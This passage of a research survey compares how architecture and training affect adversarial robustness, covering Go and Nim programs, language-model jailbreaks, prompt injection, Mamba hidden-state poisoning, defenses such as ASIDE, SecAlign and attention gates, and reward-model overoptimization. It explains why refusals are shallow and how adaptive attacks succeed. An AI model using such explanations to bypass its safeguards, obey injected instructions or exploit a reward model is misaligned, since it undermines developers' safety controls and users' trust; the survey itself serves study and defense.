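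The experiments used two small games. In one, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a self-play program that had trained for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against a program that had trained with 80 opponents. But each opponent had trained for as long as the program, so the defence required about 81 times as much computation as self-play. When the attackers kept training, they eventually outperformed the programs trained with many opponents on average, while their results against the self-play programs got worse. Part of the measured benefit may therefore depend on when the attack stops.

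In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other must infer it from the first player's movements. Attacks failed in the original game but began to work when the researchers let each player send one of 50 meaningless symbols at every step. The symbols did not affect the score, so a perfect player would ignore them. Training against two opponents removed most of the weakness, and training against 16 was no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, Go could need a very large number of training opponents.

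Other methods choose the opponents more carefully. One of them, policy-space response oracles, keeps every strategy learned so far and computes the best mix of them. It then trains a new strategy against that mix and adds it to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first strategy is rock, the method adds paper. Paper is the better of the two, so the method trains against it and adds scissors. The best mix of all three is a third of each, which no reply can exploit. Self-play produces the same three strategies but discards the old ones.

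AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, was trained in a league of programs with different goals. Some trained only to find weaknesses in the current main programs. The main programs trained against the whole league and played more often against the members that beat them. AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level, but that rank measures results against people, and KataGo's record shows that such results are a poor guide to exploitability.

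DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, changes the training objective instead of collecting opponents to train against. When two players of rock-paper-scissors gradually adjust to each other, their strategies can circle around the even mix of the three moves without reaching it. DeepNash adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the learning settle. The resulting strategy becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In theory, the sequence approaches a strategy with zero exploitability, but a trained network only approximates each step.

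Stratego players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so a good player has to be unpredictable. In Go, both players see the whole board, and a perfect player could always choose the same move in the same position. So a population of training opponents would help in Go mainly by discovering weaknesses such as the ring. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying policy-space response oracles and DeepNash's method for this purpose, but did not test either.

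### Nim and the parity rule

Self-play fails at Nim for a reason that better opponents might not fix. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can find the right move by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, some move makes every count even, and that move wins.

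With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first column has one 1, the next two have two each, and the last has five. Removing the heap of 9 wins because it leaves counts of 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are all even. Changing a single digit changes a count's parity, which is whether it is odd or even. A player who cannot see one digit of a column therefore learns nothing about that column's parity from the others, whereas a partial view of a Go board still gives some idea of who is ahead.

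In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input in sequence and keeps a memory of what it has read. With seven heaps, the network chose moves almost no better than random, and a search of four million lines of play from the opening position found none of the three winning moves. Even so, the program's rating against its own earlier versions had risen for about 420 rounds of training.

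The five-heap program did better but still had serious gaps. In one position it gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and four million lines of search did not correct it. Zhou and Riis report that the network correctly judged about 90% of all five-heap positions as wins or losses, but a program that called every position a win would score the same, because the player to move is winning in 3,456 of the 3,840 positions. The accuracy of its moves is better evidence of what it learned.

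Two further experiments tested whether self-play was the problem. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network. Self-play with search could therefore produce useful training data on this small board, and the network had not learned all it could from it. However, a table cannot generalise, so it would not help on boards with too many positions to visit them all.

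The other experiment changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The same network learned to play well within ten rounds of training. This rules out some simple faults in the program, but the new game is not closely comparable to the original, because the best plan is always to take one counter at a time and the network has hardly anything to calculate. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they tried only one kind of network and did not search widely for better settings.

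In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) used supervised learning instead of self-play to train two networks on the same million positions from 20-heap Nim, with every winning move correctly labelled. On new positions, the network that received only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time. The other network also received the board before the opponent's last move, and it chose a winning move more than 99.9% of the time. The networks had the same design, except that the one given two boards had a larger first layer.

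The earlier board helps because every example began with an even number of 1s in every binary column. The opponent then changed one heap, so the network only has to compare that heap before and after. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two 1s in each column. If the opponent reduces the 3 to 1, 11 becomes 01, and only the twos column changes. Removing the heap of 2 makes that column even again. Given only the current board, the network would have to count the 1s in every column across all 20 heaps.

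Both networks were trained on the same positions and labels with the same loss, and only the network that was given a single board failed to learn. Noisy self-play results or useless examples therefore cannot explain its failure. Each network was trained only once, but the difference between them is very large.

Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity on boards of unlimited size if they are made of on-off units whose weights and thresholds stay within fixed limits as the board grows. A small number of active inputs is always enough to switch on such a unit, so the network can combine many local checks but cannot count across the whole board.

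The theorem doesn't cover the networks in either set of experiments. An ordinary network can compute parity with one hidden layer that has as many units as there are inputs. The kth unit switches on when at least k inputs are 1, and adding the units' outputs with alternating signs gives the parity. If five inputs are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are, it is 0. A network with memory can also keep a running parity as it reads one heap after another. For networks like these, the difficulty is learning the rule from examples.

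The training objective is correctly specified in Nim, because winning every possible game requires perfect play. The programs seem to fail because of how networks learn Nim's parity rule, and the failure depends on the form of the input. But Nim is not a close model of KataGo's weakness. The Nim programs fail on ordinary positions without any adversary, while KataGo plays ordinary Go extremely well. Judging a ring also doesn't depend on parity, as Nim's rule does, and KataGo can learn to judge most rings from added examples.

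### Whether failed repairs count against the data explanation

If a shortage of ring positions were the whole cause, adding enough of them should remove the weakness, but it is hard to say how many are enough. Even after the increase, fewer than 1% of self-play games started from an added position, and many of those positions came from a few known attacks. A supporter of the data explanation can fairly argue that KataGo has still seen too few kinds of ring. But someone could say the same after any failure, so the argument has little value without a prediction of how fast the weakness should shrink.

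One prediction is that new attacks should take more compute to train as the defender meets more varied rings. The nine-round experiment partly supports this. The first attacker reached opponents searching 1,024 visits after 238 processor-days, while the ninth took 1,005 processor-days to reach 512 visits. The comparison is rough because the targets for moving on to a stronger opponent differed and progress was erratic. KataGo's own training shows no such trend, although its attackers are also hard to compare.

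The failed repairs are better evidence against the idea that data alone are responsible. The number of examples needed depends partly on the learner. In the work of Schmidt and colleagues, adding a rounding step reduced the number needed to learn a robust rule to one. In Riis's experiment, a million positions were enough for a network given two boards but nearly useless for a network given one. People learn to handle rings from a few examples, while KataGo seems to need many examples of each variant. So both the rarity of rings in ordinary games and the network's poor generalisation from one ring to another can cause the weakness.

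## Language models with the architecture or the training changed

An adversary can make a language model fail in two ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email. Refusal depends on the content of a request, while resisting a prompt injection depends on where the words came from, because the same sentence may be a proper command from the user and an improper one in an email. The software around the model can often identify the source of each word and pass that information to the network, so prompt injection has a possible architectural remedy that jailbreaks lack.

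### Replacing the transformer

In a transformer, attention can draw on any earlier word. A state-space model such as Mamba instead reads the text in order and keeps a summary h of fixed size, which it updates at each word:

new h = A·h + B·x

Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, and each new word affects how much of the old summary the model keeps and how much new information it adds. If the model multiplies the old summary by 0.3 for six words in a row, less than 0.1% of it remains, and the model cannot go back to the text to recover what it lost. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that certain short phrases can make Mamba forget in this way.

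The researchers compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. Each model read the abstract of a scientific paper, then a disruptive phrase, then six more abstracts, and answered true-or-false questions about the first. Guessing would score 50%. Mamba's accuracy fell from 62% without a phrase to about 55% on average over seven phrases. Pythia stayed close to 52%, but this was so near guessing that the phrases could hardly lower it. The researchers added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer trained to follow instructions, which answered nearly every question correctly with or without the phrases. They knew of no open Mamba model of similar size with such training, so in the only well-matched pair the transformer could hardly do the task. Neither model in that pair had any safety training, so the comparison measures lost information rather than failures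 to refuse.

Attention layers help only partly. The seven phrases barely reduced the accuracy of Jamba-1.7-Mini, a larger model that combines attention layers with Mamba layers. But in prompt-injection tests, adding similar text raised the attack's average score from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for a small Llama transformer, and lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for a large one. These models also differed in training. One phrase from an automated search reduced accuracy to chance for Mamba, Pythia and Jamba, even though Pythia uses attention and Jamba had instruction training. Three instruction-trained transformers resisted the same phrase.

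A mixture of experts keeps the transformer's attention but sends each word through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This design is still vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture of experts, and Llama-3.3-70B, which uses all its weights for every word. The best attackers succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B and 99% against Llama-3.3-70B. The two models also differ in size, data and safety training, so the similar rates do not show that the design has no effect. Some mixtures of experts also have a weakness specific to their design. In a small demonstration in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed that one user's text could change the answers to other requests in the same batch, because the requests competed for the same experts.

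A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in the words over several rounds, in any order. The network is usually a transformer, but it learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Comparing it with an ordinary language model therefore tests a different training objective and a different flow of information at the same time.

Diffusion language models can also be jailbroken. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Prompt* that LLaDA-8B gave harmful answers to 14% of plainly harmful requests, but to all of them after either of two existing jailbreak methods had reworded them. A newer method, which exploits the model's ability to generate words in any order, succeeded 97% of the time. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* that a word placed anywhere in the answer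 affects all the remaining blanks at once. They add that attacks optimised for left-to-right generation must be adapted to work on diffusion models. A diffusion model, like a vision transformer, may therefore look safer than it is until someone adapts the attack.

Diffusion also gives defenders more to measure, because the network produces internal activity for every blank before it writes anything. Hazimeh and colleagues built a detector that uses this activity and the activity on the request. It cut the average success rate of existing attacks from 63% to 3% on LLaDA-8B, but only from 44% to 13% on Dream-7B, another diffusion model, where one attack method still succeeded 87% of the time.

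### Why refusals fail

None of these comparisons used two architectures with the same safety training, so they cannot show how much the architecture contributes to a model's failure to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) traces such failures to two problems in training.

One cause of vulnerability is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a request can bring these goals into conflict. Suppose that training in effect scores an answer by adding its helpfulness to twice its harmlessness. A refusal that is 1 point more harmless but 3 points less helpful than a harmful answer then scores 1 point lower. The objective is misspecified, because the developers would want the refusal to score higher.

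The other problem is that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. A model learns to understand language from an enormous amount of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wu's explanation of why Go programs misjudge rings is similar.

Recent tests support this second explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attack techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to succeed, and finds that reinforcement learning for safety increased this amount unevenly, with the largest increases for requests involving expert advice and disinformation. A model that had learned a general concept of harm should have improved more evenly,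 although some kinds of request may be harder to learn to refuse.

Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a standard refusal was enough to make it about as safe as a safety-trained one.

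A simple calculation suggests why safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer. The probability of a full refusal is the probability that the model opens with a refusal times the probability that it then completes it. Suppose that before safety training a model opens with a refusal 1% of the time and completes 90% of the refusals it starts. Raising the 1% to 99% makes full refusals 99 times as common, while raising the 90% to 100% makes them only 11% more common. If the training examples also never show an answer that starts badly and then recovers, nothing teaches the model to recover. Once an attack gets past the opening, the model therefore behaves much as it did before safety training.

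*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a model's reply at various points in a harmful answer and measured the network's activity there. The longer the answer, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful from harmless text. The architecture can therefore represent the harm late in an answer, but training has not taught the model to act on it.

Changing the training changes where the effect appears. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several attacks less successful but did not stop them all. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and write down a decision before it answers. After this training, the differences between the trained and untrained models were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. This suggests that shallow refusals come from how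 developers train the model, not from a limit of the transformer.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model's probabilities for text as a mixture of a badly behaved source and a well-behaved one:

P = α·P(bad) + (1 − α)·P(good)

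Safety training lowers the weight α. The theorem assumes that α stays above zero and that the two sources remain distinguishable. The sources are distinguishable if, for each further sentence from the bad source, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the bad source to its probability under the good one is at least β on average.

By Bayes' rule, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by about e^β. Ignoring constants, a prompt can therefore bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad source's if its length in sentences is about

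(log(1/α) + log(1/ε)) / β

With α at one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, about 18 sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only about seven.

The proof concerns probabilities, so it applies to transformers, state-space models and any other design that fits its assumptions. Critics can object to those assumptions because training may change the two sources themselves, not only their weights. If training made the model treat both kinds of prompt alike, β would fall towards zero and the required prompt length would grow without limit. A developer can also cap the length of prompts or check answers with a separate program. The theorem explains why lowering the frequency of a behaviour gives weak protection, but it does not prove that every safety-trained model can be broken.

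### Instructions and data in one sequence

Defenses against prompt injection allow a more direct comparison of architecture and training, because some build the separation of instructions from data into the network and others train an existing network to keep the two separate.

A language model reads its input as a single sequence, in which markers show whether text comes from the developer, the user or an outside source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models often judge the source of text by its style instead of its markers. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while it read the same web text inside different markers, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When applied to a conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning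 with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that attributed everything to the user. In 1,000 prompt-injection trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where confusion about the source of text was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Training could produce the flaw that Ye and colleagues call structural, even if nothing is wrong with the layers. In ordinary conversations the style and the marker nearly always agree, so a network that relies on style has about the same average loss as one that relies on markers. Training therefore does little to favor the markers, much as KataGo's training did little to teach it the superko exception.

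Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the blame on the architecture. They argue that no training can guarantee complete protection while instructions and data share one internal representation. Part of the argument is a standard formula for the lowest possible error rate in telling two equally common sources apart:

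lowest error = (1 − TV)/2

TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' representations. It is 0 if they are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the error rate is at least 5%.

The overlap is certain at the input, because the word "the" has the same representation in a command and in an email. Deeper layers combine each word with its context, including the markers, and there the proof assumes an overlap instead of deriving it. The rest of the argument, that finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour for every possible encoding of a message, applies to learned systems generally. The result therefore rules out a guarantee but gives no estimate of how often a well-trained transformer must fail. It does not apply to networks that keep the two kinds of text apart by design, or to systems in which an outside program authorises each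 action.

### Marking the source of every word

One way to build in the separation is to represent each word differently depending on its source. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by adding a learned vector for each kind of source. The paper also varied the training data, which gives the crossed design needed to separate the effects of architecture and training. One data set taught an instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which trains the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in outside text. The table shows the share of attacks that each version of the model resisted when another language model repeatedly refined them.

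| Training data | Ordinary network | With source vectors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 39.9% | 57.2% | 17.3 |
| Instruction-following examples | 13.5% | 34.6% | 21.2 |
| Instruction-hierarchy examples | 65.4% | 69.7% | 4.3 |

The hierarchy data alone added 25.5 points over the ordinary network trained on ordinary conversations, and the source vectors alone added 17.3. Using both added 29.8, much less than the sum, so their effects seem to overlap. The test was narrow because the attacks were only meant to make the model produce one particular word.

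*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers. For words that are data, ASIDE replaces each pair (a, b) of these numbers with (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but points at a right angle to the original. The rotation adds no weights, and each word's role is available to the network from the first layer.

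An experiment on six language models compared an ordinary version of each with one that used source vectors and one that used ASIDE. All three versions were fine-tuned in the same way on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none containing attacks. The ordinary version also received markers and a written explanation of which text was data. ASIDE raised a score for separating instructions from data by 12 to 44 points. It also lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of hidden instructions and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Source vectors made almost no difference on average, which conflicts with the results in the table above.

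Further evidence suggests that the rotation itself matters. When Zverev and colleagues left the hidden instruction unrotated in a network trained with ASIDE, the network followed it almost twice as often. But these benchmarks use fixed attacks, so the improvement may not hold against an attack redesigned for ASIDE. The method may also be hard to transfer to other models. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost the ability to use software tools and completed only 10% of the tasks on one benchmark.

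### Training a model to ignore hidden instructions

*SecAlign* (2024) does not change the model's architecture. It trains the model on pairs of answers to text containing a hidden instruction. One answer in each pair follows the user and the other follows the hidden instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. In the original tests, simple attacks almost always failed, and optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as they did against StruQ, an earlier method based on ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggested that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers.

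Later tests weakened that claim. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) noted that the original success rates came mainly from tests with a single hidden instruction, and found that adaptive attacks made StruQ and SecAlign less effective. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for an attacker with full access to the network. It succeeded against SecAlign 75% of the time on a Mistral model and 57% of the time on a Llama model.

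Two studies from October 2026 start from an updated SecAlign recipe and improve it in different ways. Shilov and colleagues kept its examples and loss but changed what training could adjust. They froze the original weights and added a gate g to each attention head, a part of a layer that computes its own attention weights. The gate scales the attention that one kind of source pays to another:

new attention to a word ∝ g × old attention to that word

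If a head attends equally to the user's request and to a hidden instruction, a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the instruction changes their shares of attention from 50% each to 91% and 9%. Each head learns its own gates, so some heads can suppress outside text while others still attend to it.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the network the same and made two changes to its training. The first was adversarial training. For each example, they searched up to 240 versions of the hidden instruction for one that worked well against the current model, then trained on it.

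The second change was to the loss. To keep the model useful, SecAlign's loss discourages it from moving too far from its original answers. But the original model often obeys hidden instructions, so this also weakens the defence. The new loss instead compares the model with how the original model behaves when the hidden instruction is removed from the text.

In both losses, an example's influence on training is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m measures how far the model has moved from the reference towards the right answer. Suppose m is 3 under the old loss, giving an influence of 0.05. If the hidden instruction had shifted the original model's log-odds by 40 towards the wrong answer, the new loss subtracts a tenth of that shift from m. This lowers m to −1 and raises the influence to 0.73. Training with the new loss therefore concentrates on the examples where hidden instructions had the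 most effect on the original model.

The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks in both studies.

| Study | Model | No added defence | SecAlign recipe | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% with gates |
| Shilov and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% with gates |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% with adversarial training, 12.3% with the new loss as well |
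| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% with adversarial training, 13.3% with the new loss as well |

For Qwen, Chen and colleagues reused the hidden instructions found for Llama instead of searching again, which may explain why adversarial training helped Qwen less. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so their final figures do not show which remedy is better. Together, the studies show that changing the architecture can greatly reduce vulnerability with the data and loss fixed, and so can changing the training with the architecture fixed. On a fixed benchmark, all three versions of GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 0%, so testing without adaptive attacks would have missed the gates' benefit.

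The low figures may still overstate how much gates protect a model. An attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 10% for one trained against the SecAlign version. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the attacker facing the gated model succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. Another attack, which had full access to the network, reached 50% success against the gated model, although it needed about three times as much computation as against the others. Chen and colleagues likewise report that their training raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35.

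The gates also add only 18,432 adjustable numbers to GPT-OSS-20B, while SecAlign trains 38 million, so part of the gates' benefit may come from limiting what training can change rather than from the architecture. SecAlign's effect on ordinary tasks supports this. Llama-3.3-70B solved 93.7% of a set of maths problems when the prompt included one worked example. It solved 93.2% with gates but only 2.0% with SecAlign, often because it answered the example instead of the actual question. Each training conversation had a single turn, so a rule such as "follow only the first instruction" could have satisfied the loss. The gated network had the same data and loss but did not learn that shortcut. More varied data might also have prevented it, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge.

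Strict separation can also make a model less useful. On a benchmark where outside text has to influence the model's next step, the gates lowered the share of tasks that Llama completed from 34% to 18%. Some users want a model to follow outside instructions, for example when it installs software, but neither a gate nor a loss can determine which of those instructions the user would approve. In one benchmark, 140 attacks succeeded against the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained, and the model also completed the user's task in 75 of those cases.

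### When the reward is itself a prediction

Training rewards a Go program for winning, which is what its designers want. Developers of language models have no simple measure of a good answer, so they often use a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The objective is misspecified wherever those scores differ from what people want.

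Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then used the smaller models' scores to select answers or to train a language model to produce better ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

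The simplest method they studied generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones, which measures how far the selection has changed the distribution. For this method, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true score closely followed the curve

gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b log d).

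With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of about 6 answers gives a true gain of 0.75. Picking the best of about 150 gives the maximum gain of 1. With about 22,000 answers, the gain falls back to 0.75 because the search increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates.

Here the search for a high-scoring answer serves as the adversary. A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the answer that maximises its score, just as an image classifier can have low ordinary risk and high robust risk. Picking the best of n answers does not train the language model, so neither the language model's architecture nor its learning algorithm can cause the decline. The reward model's architecture could still affect which errors it makes, but an experiment that uses only transformers cannot measure that effect.

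In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that, like SecAlign, train directly on pairs of answers. Even without a separate reward model, answer quality still tended to rise and then fall as the model moved further from its starting point.

Combining several reward models helps only when their errors differ. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining reward models worked better if they had been pretrained separately than if they differed only in fine-tuning. But all the models shared some errors, which language models still exploited. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for answers that a reward model overrated and added them to its training data. Language models could then be trained with that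 reward model for longer before they exploited its errors.

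## Effects of size and computation

If models were vulnerable only because they had too few parameters (weights), larger models should be less vulnerable. But as developers make models larger, they also tend to increase the ordinary training data, the adversarial training, and the computation at the time of use. This computation includes the positions a Go program searches and the reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

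### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied model size and adversarial training separately. Their best-controlled evidence about size comes from Pythia, a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all ten on the same roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the models differ in little except size. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, a stronger family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They estimate that the smallest of these models was trained on more text than the others, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

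They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were to detect spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, choose the more helpful of two conversations, choose the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords match, and pick the longer of two words. On unaltered emails, the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate and the largest 99%, so ordinary skill alone does not explain a difference in how well they detect spam under attack.

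Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the text. Its success rate is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly without the string but gets wrong with it. The simplest attack tries random strings. BEAST builds a string one token at a time and keeps the seven best partial strings at each step. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradient to find promising replacements for the tokens in the string, tests them and keeps the best one.

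Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on word lengths size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. The researchers kept these attacks short, with only ten steps of GCG on film reviews, so that success rates would not all be near 100%. A longer attack would succeed more often against the largest model too.

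The results were more regular in a seventh test, in which Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 models with harmful requests that the models had at first refused. Each larger model was more robust than the last. But Qwen's developers had already given these versions safety training, which the classifiers lacked, and the researchers suggest that the larger models had learned more from it.

### Size combined with adversarial training

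To test this idea, the researchers trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they used the current model to attack 200 training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more computation because they have more parameters. This increase outweighed the saving from fewer rounds, so smaller models took less computation overall to make robust. All sizes improved at about the same rate during training, so larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not widen it.

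Size helped more when the attack differed from those used in training. After training on strings at the end of the text, large models also resisted most attacks that placed the string 90% of the way through the text, while some small models stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Larger models generalised better to a slightly different attack, but not to a very different one.

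### Reading the offence-defence slope

Howe and colleagues then asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computation. For each model size, they worked out a slope as follows:

1. Save the model after each round of adversarial training and record D, the computation spent on that training so far, including the search for attacks.
2. Run GCG against each saved model and record A, the computation per input that it needs to reach a 2% success rate.
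3. Plot the logarithm of A against the logarithm of D. The slope s of the resulting line means that A grows in proportion to D^s.

Suppose the slope s is 0.5, and after 10¹⁵ operations of adversarial training an attacker needs 10¹² operations per input to succeed 2% of the time. If the defender uses 100 times as much computation, the attacker needs only 100^0.5 = 10 times as much, or 10¹³ operations per input. If both sides double their computation, the attacker needs 1.41 times as much as before but has twice as much, so the success rate rises above 2%. If s were 1, doubling the computation on both sides would leave the success rate unchanged.

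The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, and it was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. A slope below 1 does not determine whether attacking or defending takes more compute. In the example, the attacker still uses far less compute than the defender, but has to use it again for every input, while the defender trains only once.

The lines for larger models favoured the defender more, although their slopes were also below 1. If, for example, moving to the next model size requires ten times as much compute for the defence and twenty times as much for the attack, a defender who increases model size along with adversarial training achieves a slope of log 20 / log 10, or about 1.3. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues. That conclusion is a long extrapolation from text classifiers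 of up to 12 billion parameters. Counting a defence as working when attacks succeed 2% of the time is also generous, because an attacker who can choose among many inputs needs only one on which the defence fails.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as size and data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted several for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets, a family of CNNs, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million artificial images made to resemble the originals. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, one of their laws would reduce to

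loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes E. In the fit, E was 0.48. The fit also predicted that the best use of 10²⁵ operations would reduce the loss to 0.53, so further scaling could lower it by only another 0.05. Poorer images raise E, which was 0.56 for one of the better image generators of the time.

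The law's predictions, converted to robust accuracy, leveled off at about 90% under attacks limited to 8/255. The researchers estimated that humans perform at about the same level. Matching them would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the day. These predictions are extrapolated far beyond the data, since one of the largest runs took a little over 10²¹ operations. The law also comes from a single family of CNNs, so its ceiling may not apply to other designs.

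The human accuracy figure is also rough. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy on all 10,000 images was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, so the figure is an upper estimate for these images. It does not measure how robust people are, because the attack searched for alterations that would fool the network, not people.

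Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels, even to a person. The team judged 727 images invalid for this reason. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%. Part of the apparent vulnerability therefore comes from invalid test images, and changes to architecture or training should not be expected to remove it.

The laws also suggested that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network of 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their 73.71% result came from a much bigger run with 500 million images.

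A transformer has since passed that score. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of ViT adversarially with generated images in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The larger, ViT-L/2, has roughly three times as many weights as ViT-B/2. An epoch is a fixed unit of training length.

| Network | Length of training | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
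|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 epochs | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 epochs | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 epochs | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 epochs | 74.97% |

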